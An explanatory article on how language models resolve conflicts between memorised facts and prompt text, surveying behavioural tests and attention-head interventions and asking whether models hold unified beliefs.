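# Competing knowledge pathways inside a language model, and whether the model has unified beliefs and goals

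## How a language model can hold several routes to one answer

Developers train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. It learns facts in the process, so most models will complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model also draws on the text in its prompt, which can contradict what it learned in training. Researchers create this conflict on purpose by stating a falsehood in the prompt, for instance that Poland's capital is London, and then asking for the capital. Some models answer London and others Warsaw. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran such prompts on 31 models and found that rewording the question, with the false statement unchanged, could shift the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points (the maximum given in the paper's abstract is 80).

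When a model gives one answer to a direct question and a different answer to another form of the same question, it is unclear which answer it believes. A single internal state may underlie both answers, with the wording distorting how that state is expressed. Or separate parts of the model may favour different answers, with the wording determining which one the model gives. The difference matters when testing for deception. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) points out that such tests presume the model has beliefs, because deception means stating something at odds with what one believes. If a model has no single belief on a question, testers have no clear standard to compare its statements with.

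### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position separately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model predicts the next word using only the final list at the last token, "in", so that list has to pick up information from "New" and "Orleans".

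That prediction consists of a raw score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Software then picks a token, usually a probable one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Each layer adds to the list of numbers it receives rather than replacing it, so at any depth the list equals the token's original list plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The heads within a layer work independently, and each adds its own output to the stream. Whatever a head or MLP adds stays there unless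 a later part of the model removes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this.

From here on, a pathway means any route through these parts by which information in the input or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) affects the answer. A circuit is a narrower term for a set of parts that researchers have identified as carrying out a task together. The model's parametric memory is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. Its context is the text available to it when the question is asked.

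### Why nothing forces the parts to agree

Because the residual stream is a sum, and the step from the stream to the logits is very nearly linear, researchers can split a logit into contributions from each part of the model. This technique is called direct logit attribution. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, applied it to factual prompts, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They found that some attention heads "misfire". When a prompt asks which country Michael Jordan comes from, one head still raises the score of "basketball", as it does on other factual prompts about Jordan. The model can still get the country right without any part correcting this head, provided other contributions raise the right country's score by more.

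The method has limits. Layer normalisation rescales the whole stream before the final step, so each part's share depends slightly on what the other parts wrote. The shares also count only direct effects, so a head that matters because a later MLP responds to it may show almost no share.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, conclude that partial, redundant and conflicting signals can coexist in the residual stream with no central mechanism to reconcile them. They add that the architecture allows this but does not require it. Later layers can read anything that earlier layers wrote, so a model could in principle learn to compare rival answers and suppress the losing one well before the output, though whether it does is an empirical question.

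Training gives only weak reasons to expect a model to have a single route to each answer. It penalises bad predictions, so it barely penalises a wrong contribution that other parts of the model outweigh. Beckmann and Queloz's review *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) collects evidence that verbatim memorisation, word-sequence statistics and rough heuristics persist in models that have also formed much more general procedures.

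### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers and only two pathways, though a real model has far more. The prompt falsely says that Poland's capital is London. One pathway draws on parametric memory and mostly favours "Warsaw". The other copies from the context and mostly favours "London".

| | Added to "Warsaw" | Added to "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Memory pathway | 4 | 1 |
| Context pathway | 1 | 4.5 |
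| Total | 5 | 5.5 |
| Total with the context pathway scaled by 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

London's logit is 0.5 higher than Warsaw's. The split of their combined probability depends only on this gap, so London's share is 1/(1 + *e*^−0.5), or about 62%. A slight rewording of the prompt might multiply everything the context pathway adds by 0.8. London's share would then fall to about 45%, and the model's preferred answer would be Warsaw.

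The memory pathway adds exactly the same amounts in both cases, so nothing the model "knows" has changed between them. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the model believed London and then Warsaw, but the pathways disagree in both cases, and the balance between them shifts only slightly. The 62% is also not a degree of confidence about Polish geography in any obvious sense, since neither pathway comes near it alone. London gets about 5% with the context pathway switched off and about 97% with the memory pathway switched off.

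Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what changes. It gives a clear result in this toy case because the two pathways do not interact, but pathways in real models often do. Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier finding that heads which favour memory and heads which favour context can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

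### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

In the London prompt, the context contradicts the model's parametric memory. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls this context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from two other kinds. It arises when facts have changed since training and a retrieved document is more up to date than the weights, or when someone plants misinformation in the documents or the conversation. In inter-context conflict, texts in the context contradict each other, as when a search returns two articles with different dates for the same event. Intra-memory conflict lies within the weights, typically because the training data contained inconsistent claims, and the model gives different answers when the same question is rephrased.

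Intra-memory conflict bears most directly on belief because it arises without any conflicting outside text. It is also the easiest type to misdiagnose. Xu and colleagues list random token selection as one of its causes, but a model that gives one answer a 62% probability and another 38% will produce both over repeated runs of the same prompt, whatever its weights contain. This variation is therefore weak evidence that the model stores two conflicting facts.

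In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) planted conflicting facts in four small models to make sure that both facts were stored. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people, gave 1,000 of them a second biography that differed in one item, such as the university, and continued training the models on all the biographies. They also trained a control version of each model on the same people without the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, one of the four, both versions' predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers. Over the last eight layers, the control's predictions continued to become more certain, while the conflicted model's became less certain as probability moved to the rival answer.

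Pham and colleagues found no single circuit that handles such conflicts, and suggest that distinct circuits may hold the competing facts. Their suggestion fits planted contradictions better than natural ones. On a dataset about real subjects, heads specialised for one of the two competing facts were much rarer. Swapping in activity from the twin also worked less well there. At the best layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it flipped 62% of answers about the fictional people and 43% of those about real subjects.

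### Cooperation, redundancy and disagreement

Finding several routes to an answer is a long way from finding several answers, and discussions of the subject often run the two together.

Different parts of a language model can support the same answer. When Pythia-2.8b is prompted for the country the Colosseum is in, some attention heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while others read from "country" and raise the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" wins because both groups raise its score. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif, in which different kinds of contributions add up to determine the answer, though each may be too weak or unspecific to do so alone. Because these routes support the same answer, they don't suggest that the model has conflicting beliefs about the Colosseum.

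Routes can also be redundant, with each sufficient to produce the answer without the other. If one is ablated, the model still gives the same answer, sometimes because a backup part contributes more. Redundancy is compatible with a single belief that has two ways to reach the output. But if a developer edits the weights to update a fact and the edit reaches only one of the routes, the two will favour different answers. Xu and colleagues list knowledge editing among the causes of intra-memory conflict.

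Routes disagree when they favour different answers to the same question. Queloz and Beckmann report an example from work on logic puzzles. Researchers identified a circuit that evaluates an argument by its form, and it correctly favours accepting the valid inference from "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" to "some apples are institutions". Other mechanisms respond to the absurd content and favour rejecting the inference. These can outweigh the formal circuit, so the model gives the wrong answer. Only disagreements like this count as evidence of conflicting beliefs, and even they may be conflicts between a belief and a simple heuristic.

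In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct club depends on the year. The last token can read the year directly, or information about the year can reach it through the tokens of the player's name. The researchers allowed only chosen positions to read the year and measured the margin between the logit of the correct answer and that of an answer correct for another year. In three models of seven to eight billion parameters, the gains in this margin from opening each route alone summed to within 5% of the gain from opening both. In a fourth model, the sum was 7% lower than the gain from opening both.

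Among queries where at least one route helped by itself, both did in 73–82% of cases. Here "helped" means only that the margin rose, not that the model would still have answered correctly, so the result falls somewhere between cooperation and redundancy. It clearly shows two pathways, but it doesn't show them disagreeing, since both mostly favour the right club.

### What a unified belief would require

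As a working definition, a unified belief is a single state that governs all the model's answers and actions bearing on one question. For the capital of Poland, these would include completing "The capital of Poland is", judging whether "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is true, and choosing a flight for a diplomat with a meeting at the Polish foreign ministry. If the belief is unified, changing that state should change them all together.

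This definition requires more than matching answers, because separate stores that learned from the same encyclopedias would usually match too. But the state could be spread over many parts of the network, and stray contributions like the misfiring basketball head wouldn't matter as long as they rarely decided the answer. A model could even meet the definition while giving answers that look incompatible. Smolin and Wilder treat belief as one hidden number per case, infer it from some of a model's responses, and test how well it predicts the rest. A model could pass this test even if it translated the number into betting decisions on a skewed scale. The final logits don't count as the belief under this definition, because although they always produce one set of probabilities, those probabilities apply to a single token, and the computation starts over with the next prompt.

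A belief could belong to the model, meaning the weights alone; to an instance, meaning the model with a particular text in its context; or to a persona, meaning the character the model takes on in a conversation, such as the helpful assistant. An instance that answers "London" after reading that Poland's capital is London might have formed a new belief, or it might be going along with the premise, as a person would in a quiz about an imaginary Europe. In either case, reading the text doesn't change the weights. Philosophers have proposed stricter and looser tests for belief than this working definition, and those tests are discussed after the evidence.

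The evidence begins with how models respond to contradictory prompts, followed by interventions on attention heads and traces of individual computations. In other studies, researchers ask a model for the same fact in several forms (one study uses the colour of bananas), search repeatedly for circuits behind the same task, or read off an answer before the model has finished. Most of the evidence for unity comes from tests of consistency across many questions and a recent search for a shared internal workspace.

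## Behavioural tests with prompts that contradict what the model learned

The simplest test for competing pathways puts a model's memory in conflict with its context. An experimenter asks a question with no supporting text, then asks it again after a passage that supports a different answer, and counts how often the model's answer changes. The test requires only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

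A changed answer could come from competing pathways, from a single belief updated on new evidence, or from obedience, where the model answers from the passage without believing it. Counting changed answers can't distinguish between these explanations, so the later experiments mostly add control over the prompt.

### How the design developed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the standard version. They took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and reported a memorisation ratio:

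*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model gave the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share on which it gave the substitute. The ratio excludes all other answers, which were common. On questions that versions of Google's T5 model had trained on, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

Swapping a name in a passage often makes the passage contradict itself. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a new, coherent passage for each false answer. To check that the memory was firm, they showed each model a passage that supported its own earlier answer and discarded the question if the answer changed. GPT-4 changed its answer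 on 4% of questions in one dataset and Vicuna-33B, an open model, on 17%.

When GPT-4 saw two false passages and none supporting its original answer, its memorisation ratio on that dataset was 9%. However, the prompt told the models to answer from the evidence provided, and following this instruction could explain most of the result. When GPT-4 saw one passage for each answer, the ratio was 65%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a careful reader would also have reason to keep their earlier view after reading equally good passages for both answers.

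### Results on newer models

Luo, Rath and colleagues (*Choosing a Side is not Enough*, 2026) ran the test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. They selected 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and had another model write an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong option for each. The five models chose the article's answer in most cases. They chose the false answer less often on an older set of questions, where the false claims are blatant.

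Only about a third of responses mentioned that the text conflicted with what the model had learned, and those responses were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. When a model mentioned the conflict in its reasoning but gave the text's answer, the memorised fact was evidently still having some effect. Reasoning that doesn't mention the conflict is harder to interpret, since written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer.

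Luo and colleagues also saw cases where a model rated a document as fully plausible when asked directly, but objected to its content when asked to use it in a task. If this happened often, it would be evidence against the model having a unified belief, but they don't report how often it happened.

The largest recent comparison covers 31 much smaller models. Fouilhé and colleagues, extending a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets on authors, athletes, companies and languages. Larger models tended to keep the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match). Training after the initial text-prediction stage had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of memorised answers by 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

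The tests also included every question without the false statement. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any of the books' authors even then, so they had no memorised answer to give when the false statement was present. Without this baseline, they would have seemed to choose the context over memorised knowledge every time.

### Instructions about which source to use

A direct test of obedience keeps the document fixed and changes the instruction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) did this with 100 factual questions, mostly about films, books and their makers. For each question, two prompts presented the same document, a single false sentence. One prompt told the model to use only the document. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

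| Model | Gave the document's answer when told to use the document | Gave it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

The first three models could still produce the memorised answer when the prompt contained the false sentence, so reading it had not erased or replaced the memory. The instruction largely determined which answer they gave. This is consistent with two pathways controlled by the instruction, but also with a model that has one belief and can report what a document says when asked. The warning about errors makes the result even harder to interpret, because it gives the model a reason to distrust the document as well as an instruction to ignore it.

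Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that instructions had a much weaker effect. They first asked each model a question in several wordings and kept the question only if the model always took the same side and rejected the alternative. They then told the model to answer from its own knowledge and showed it a passage. GPT-5.2 was 89% accurate when the passage agreed with the model's earlier answer, 34% when the passage made a plausible case for the other answer, and 72% when the contrary passage was implausible. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not this pattern.

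So obedience can't be the whole explanation, at least for GPT-5.2. Updating remains possible, because a model persuaded by a passage would give its new view when asked for its own knowledge. This is more plausible here than it would be for capital cities, because Sun and colleagues drew their questions from datasets in which a question has more than one defensible answer, such as what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They also used whole passages, while Jeripity Venkata used one sentence, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

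Memory also affects answers when the model is told to ignore it. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its memory in an implausible way than if the passage agreed with it. To check for this kind of interference, *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the familiar people, places and dates in a document with invented ones, keeping the question and the steps needed to answer it unchanged. A difference in scores between the two versions suggests that what the model had already learned about the familiar names affected its answers.

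### Whether deference is sensible updating

There is a good case for deferring to the context, which is often newer or more specific than what the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested cases where the document was wrong and cases where the model's unaided answer was wrong. Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 90% of the time when only the document was right, and 31% of the time when only its own answer was right. For GPT-4o the figures were 90% and 61%. Both models did better than if they had always adopted the document's answer, though GPT-4o not by much.

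Wu and colleagues also altered the answers by different amounts. In one example, GPT-4o answered without the document that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg. It accepted 45 mg when the document gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Across the dataset, models adopted an altered answer less often when it was further from their own or when they had given their own answer a high probability. Jeripity Venkata likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, after committing to an answer, changed it on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 72% of questions about well-known ones.

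These gradients are what sensible updating predicts, but competing pathways predict them too. Bayes' rule shows why. If *D* is a document saying that Poland's capital is London, then

log [P(London | *D*) / P(Warsaw | *D*)] = log [P(London) / P(Warsaw)] + log [P(*D* | London) / P(*D* | Warsaw)]

The first term on the right is the prior belief, and the second is the strength of the document as evidence. In the invented example of Warsaw and London, the memory pathway favoured Warsaw by 3 and the context pathway favoured London by 3.5. If these scores are log-odds, the prior is about 20 to 1 for Warsaw, and the document is about 33 times more likely to appear if the capital is London. Combining the two gives the same 62% for London as before. Two pathways that add their scores can therefore be performing a single reasonable update.

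If a model treats a passage in its prompt as evidence, the passage's influence should depend on how reliable and specific it is. That influence shouldn't change much when someone pastes the same sentence twice or adds a paragraph about something else. Fouilhé and colleagues made several such changes to their prompts about capitals. The table shows the share of prompts on which a model rated the false capital above the true one.

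| Change to the prompt | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false statement appears twice | Pythia-2.8B | 29% | at least 85% |
| 128 tokens about plant cells come between the statement and the question | Pythia-2.8B | 29% | 93% |
| "is London" becomes "is not London" | Pythia-160M | 96% | 97% |
| "is London" becomes "is not London" | Pythia-12B | 51% | 9% |

The smallest Pythia model favours London whether the prompt asserts or denies that London is the capital. It seems to copy a nearby city name, mostly regardless of what the sentence says about it. The 12-billion-parameter model mostly responds correctly to the denial, so it is more plausible that this model updates on what the prompt says. But it still preferred the denied city on 26% of prompts with the plant-cell text in between.

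The evidence from question wording is more open to dispute. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital after "Q: What is the capital of Poland?" but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A defender of unified belief could say that "of course" signals common knowledge, so the model is making a different guess about what the writer will say next. This explanation works less well for the plant-cell paragraph, which had opposite effects on different models, lowering the rate of false answers by 39 points in a three-billion-parameter Ministral model.

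All these prompts were raw text with no chat formatting, and models that normally write out their reasoning could not do so. The results are therefore little evidence about how GPT-5.5 or Claude would behave. In the older experiment by Xie and colleagues, Llama2-7B's memorisation ratio was 33% when the supporting passage came before the opposing one and 83% when it came after. GPT-4's ratio barely changed, from 61% to 63%, so some of the arbitrariness may just be a weakness of small models.

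Facts that change pose a different problem for the updating account. Someone who last checked years ago should readily accept a new document about who is prime minister, but be slower to accept one about who wrote a classic novel. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, describes the opposite pattern. Of the properties tested, changeability most consistently predicted that context would fail to persuade the model. The changeable facts included disputed ones, though, and a single document is weaker evidence about a disputed matter.

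In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98% of the time when the user's message said "You said" followed by the model's earlier answer, and 84% of the time when that answer appeared as the model's own previous turn. In both versions the earlier answer is part of the context, so the model can copy it like any other text, although he takes the second version to bring parametric memory into play. The second version also differed by including a statement that a new source disagreed. The models' unaided accuracy was only 40–62%, so in many cases they were giving up an answer that was already wrong.

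No single study controls for everything. Luo and colleagues and Sun and colleagues best check whether a model firmly holds the answer that the prompt contradicts. Both Jeripity Venkata and Sun and colleagues vary the instruction, and Wu and colleagues vary the plausibility of the claim by measured amounts. Fouilhé and colleagues make the clearest use of prompt changes that carry no evidence, but they test the weakest models. A further control would be to ask about consequences of the new answer, since a real change of belief should also change the model's answers about those. Tests that ask many questions about one belief address this problem.

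### Conflicts between passages

In inter-context conflicts, parts of the prompt contradict each other, so the model defers to something in the prompt whichever answer it gives. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,781 such cases in the ContextConflict dataset, presented in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. Three of its six conflict types have a correct answer: misinformation, faulty inference, and claims that hold at different times. The others call for a summary that covers the different perspectives, levels of detail, or people and things that share a name.

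The test covered seven models, all released in 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 was the most accurate on conflicts over time (68%) and misinformation (62%), while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on faulty inference, with only 44%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 20%, 28% and 25% on these three categories, respectively.

Yang and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to distinguish conflicting sets of passages from consistent ones using Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations at each layer. For most conflict types, probes in the middle to late layers gave a conflicting set the higher score in more than 85% of random pairings with a consistent set, compared with 50% for guessing. They found similar trends in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Llama's activations therefore contain information about conflicts that its answers often don't reflect.

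Yang and colleagues call this awareness, which is a strong word for it. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Conflicts over time, which are among the first to become detectable, also come with explicit dates that a probe could exploit. And a model doesn't need two beliefs to detect that two articles disagree, since a person with a single settled view would notice it too.

The effect of passage order is better evidence that something other than the passages' content decides the outcome. When documents described different entities with the same name, the first one accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama's summaries. With about three documents per case, an even split would have given it roughly a third. The first passage had the most influence in all seven models.

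To counter this, Yang and colleagues shifted the model's activations towards the average of the activations it produced when reading each passage alone. Llama's accuracy on time-related conflicts rose from 20% to 39% with no change to the weights or the prompt, so in many of these cases the model already had what it needed to answer correctly. GPT-OSS-20B, which started at 63%, gained less than one percentage point.

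## Interventions on attention heads that carry memory and context

Unlike behavioural tests, which vary the prompt, interventions keep the prompt fixed and change part of the model, so any change in the answer must come from that part. Most interventions on knowledge conflicts target attention heads, because only they can carry information from a false statement earlier in the prompt to the last token.

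Early experiments seemed to show that some attention heads carry the memorised answer and others carry the answer from the context. But later work found that some supposed memory heads mainly stop the model from repeating its prompt, and that others have the opposite effect when the prompt changes.

### Measuring and scaling one head

To measure one head's contribution on the London prompt, a researcher runs the model and records the vector *o* that the head adds to the residual stream at the last token. The model's output weights contain a vector *u* for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product of *o* with a token's vector is the amount that the head adds to that token's logit, leaving aside the rescaling before the final step. The head's effect on the choice between the two cities is the difference:

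Δ = *o* · *u*(London) − *o* · *u*(Warsaw)

A positive Δ means the head favours London, and a negative Δ means it favours Warsaw. Averaging Δ over many prompts identifies the heads that consistently favour one source. This method is direct logit attribution applied to two rival answers, so it too captures only direct effects.

Δ doesn't distinguish a head that raises one answer's logit from a head that lowers the other's. In the invented example, London's logit was 5.5 and Warsaw's was 5. Adding 1 to Warsaw's logit and subtracting 1 from London's both give a head a Δ of −1, and either would make Warsaw the top answer, but only the head that adds to Warsaw's logit could be recalling anything.

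The researcher tests whether the head affects the answer by multiplying its output by a number α and running the model again. Setting α to 0 ablates the head, and a value above 1 strengthens it. A negative α reverses the head's contribution, so it makes the answer it normally promotes less likely. A narrower version scales a single attention weight, such as the last token's attention to "London" in that head.

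### A head that affects capital cities

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They had each model write out an answer and checked which city it contained.

The training text of the Pythia models is public, so researchers could count how often each place appears in it. Models gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in the training text. They gave the false capital in the prompt less often when that city was common, so Beijing replaced the correct answer less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, and this increase appeared first for the countries mentioned most frequently.

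Like the gradients in the behavioural tests, these frequency effects are consistent with either competing pathways or a single belief that is firmer where the training data contains more evidence. For example, a model trained on more text about Beijing has more evidence that Beijing is not the capital of Poland.

Yu and colleagues then calculated the logit difference for all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, using 200 prompts, and tried scaling the most promising ones. The most effective intervention multiplied one "memory head" in layer 15 by −0.7. Across the full set of prompts, the model gave the false capital in 86% of answers, up from 26% (the abstract has 88%), and the memorised capital in 4%, down from 43%. After the intervention, the country's frequency in the training text no longer made much difference to its answers.

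Moving the answers the other way was much harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Strengthening an "in-context head" in layer 19 raised the share of false answers by 12 percentage points.

The 86% came from running the head in reverse, since α was negative, so it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that head. The intervention also changed the form of the answers. The share of Pythia-1.4b's answers that began with "The capital of [country] is" rose from about 13% to 91%, and 92% of the answers with this opening gave the false city, so the model was largely repeating the false sentence from its prompt.

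When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer in-context answers, and more answers that were neither. The head therefore did not control memory in general. When they translated its weights into words, they found many geographical terms, such as "Italy", "Greece" and "Brazil", and concluded that the head deals with geography more than with truth.

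### Favouring the fact by suppressing copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, was tested on 10,000 of these prompts, and Pythia-6.9B on another 10,000. GPT-2 predicted the false word ("Google" in this example) on 96% of its prompts. Attention contributed more to this outcome than the MLPs, mostly in the second half of the network.

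Two of GPT-2's attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (named for their layer and head numbers), supplied almost 70% of the head contributions that favoured the true word. Ablating both reduced the rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Most of GPT-2's true answers therefore depended on these heads, but the change affected only about 350 prompts in 10,000.

Heads L10H7 and L11H10 read mainly from the false word, "Google", as do the heads that favour the false answer. A head that recalls who makes the iPhone would presumably read from "iPhone" instead. L10H7 and L11H10 each lowered the false word's logit by about 1.1, more than any other head in the network, and gave the true word less support than the average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues concluded that the true answer prevails mainly because these heads suppress the false word. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to that word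 by five, true answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised true answers from 30% to 50%.

If these heads suppress copying, they should do it even when the copied word is true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by replacing the false word in each prompt with the correct one, so the model only had to repeat a true sentence. When they multiplied the heads' attention by ten, both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B gave the correct word less than 70% of the time. Pythia mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. Heads that suppressed only false words would not have had this effect. The large multiplier probably didn't just damage the model, at least in GPT-2, because strengthening random heads by up to ten times made little difference on the original prompts.

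When the false word was suppressed, much of what looked like factual recall in GPT-2 was copying from a different part of the prompt. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the correct answer was already part of the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the two heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true word nor the false one. Pythia-6.9B had more real knowledge to use, since its true answers rose from about 30% to about 40% even when the subject's name didn't contain the answer.

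The capital-city head that Yu and colleagues found may also work by suppression. When they reversed it, the model began repeating whole sentences from the prompt, as would be expected if the head normally suppresses copying. The geographical vocabulary in its weights is consistent with this, because it shows which words the head affects but not whether the head raises or lowers their scores. Campregher and colleagues didn't run their true-word test on this head, so the question is open.

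Ortu and colleagues also grouped their prompts by how similar the true and false words were in meaning. Models favored the true word more often when the two were similar, with Pythia-6.9B doing so almost 45% of the time in the most similar group. This seems to conflict with the idea that models update sensibly on what they read, because a falsehood close to the truth should usually be more believable. In the ClashEval experiments, models were more willing to adopt altered answers that were close to their own. However, word similarity is only a rough measure of plausibility.

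### How far the specialised heads generalise

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments by Ortu and colleagues and extended them to Llama 3.1 8B. The original paper reported keeping only prompts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 ranked the true word first on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After refiltering the data, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced the main results for GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

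Llama's heads were much less specialised. Only one head strongly favoured the false word, and support for the true word was spread over many heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the head favouring the false word, or multiplied by five the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true one, the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%.

They suggest that Llama may spread the work more widely, or that the measurement may miss the heads that matter. There is some reason to suspect the measurement, because about half of each word's final logit appeared only in the last layer, which they could not explain. Either way, finding two or three heads that decide the answer in one model is poor evidence that another model has an equivalent set.

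The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. Dotsinski and colleagues varied the first word of GPT-2's prompts and, in a separate test, replaced the repeated sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows true answers as a share of all answers that were either the true or the false word.

| Prompt | Heads unchanged | Attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the false word multiplied by five |
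|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| Begins with "Redefine" | 5% | 46% |
| Begins with "Assess" | 6% | 49% |
| Begins with "Redefine" and ends with a question | 50% | 94% |

Asking a question had as much effect as altering the heads. The question breaks up the near-verbatim repetition, so GPT-2 no longer has a half-finished copy of an earlier sentence to complete. The 94% figure overstates the result because it excludes about a third of those prompts, where the model gave neither word. As a share of all the prompts, the figure is 64%.

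Campregher and colleagues found a similar effect without questions. When they changed the opening statement to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and kept the original ending, GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 4% to 22% without any intervention.

The subject of the prompt also affects which heads matter. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 made most answers true only for prompts about vehicles, computers and telecoms. Prompts about vehicles and computers made up more than half of the original data, and the company's name often appears in the product's name. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. Its average effect is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

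These two reproductions share a co-author and come from the same university, so they are not fully independent. But they used different controls, and both confirmed that the heads in GPT-2 affect the answer by suppressing copying.

### Heads that serve both sources

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested a stronger claim, which they attribute to Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), that some heads carry only memory and others carry only context. If so, removing one kind of head should make the model answer from the other source when the two conflict. They asked Gemma-2b for capital cities, using prompts that contained no false statement, one false sentence, or a false paragraph, such as one describing Beijing as the heart of France.

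Removing almost any layer's attention or MLP made the true capital less likely when the prompt contained no falsehood, but more likely after the false paragraph.

The effect of removing an individual head could also reverse. Li and colleagues picked the four heads whose removal most increased the false capital's probability after a single false sentence, by 11 to 18 percentage points. After the false paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered the false capital's probability by 13 and 17 points and raised the true one's by 7 and 9. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the context's answer would more naturally be called a memory head. For the two heads that reversed, either label fits in only one of the conditions.

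Li and colleagues call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. They argue that a head's role depends on the input it receives from earlier layers, so removing several heads together can have unexpected effects. After the false paragraph, Gemma gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Removing the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and removing the top three by the same measure raised it to 24%. Removing the top ten raised it to only 14%, although each of the ten had helped when removed alone. Backup parts that compensate for removed ones could also contribute to this.

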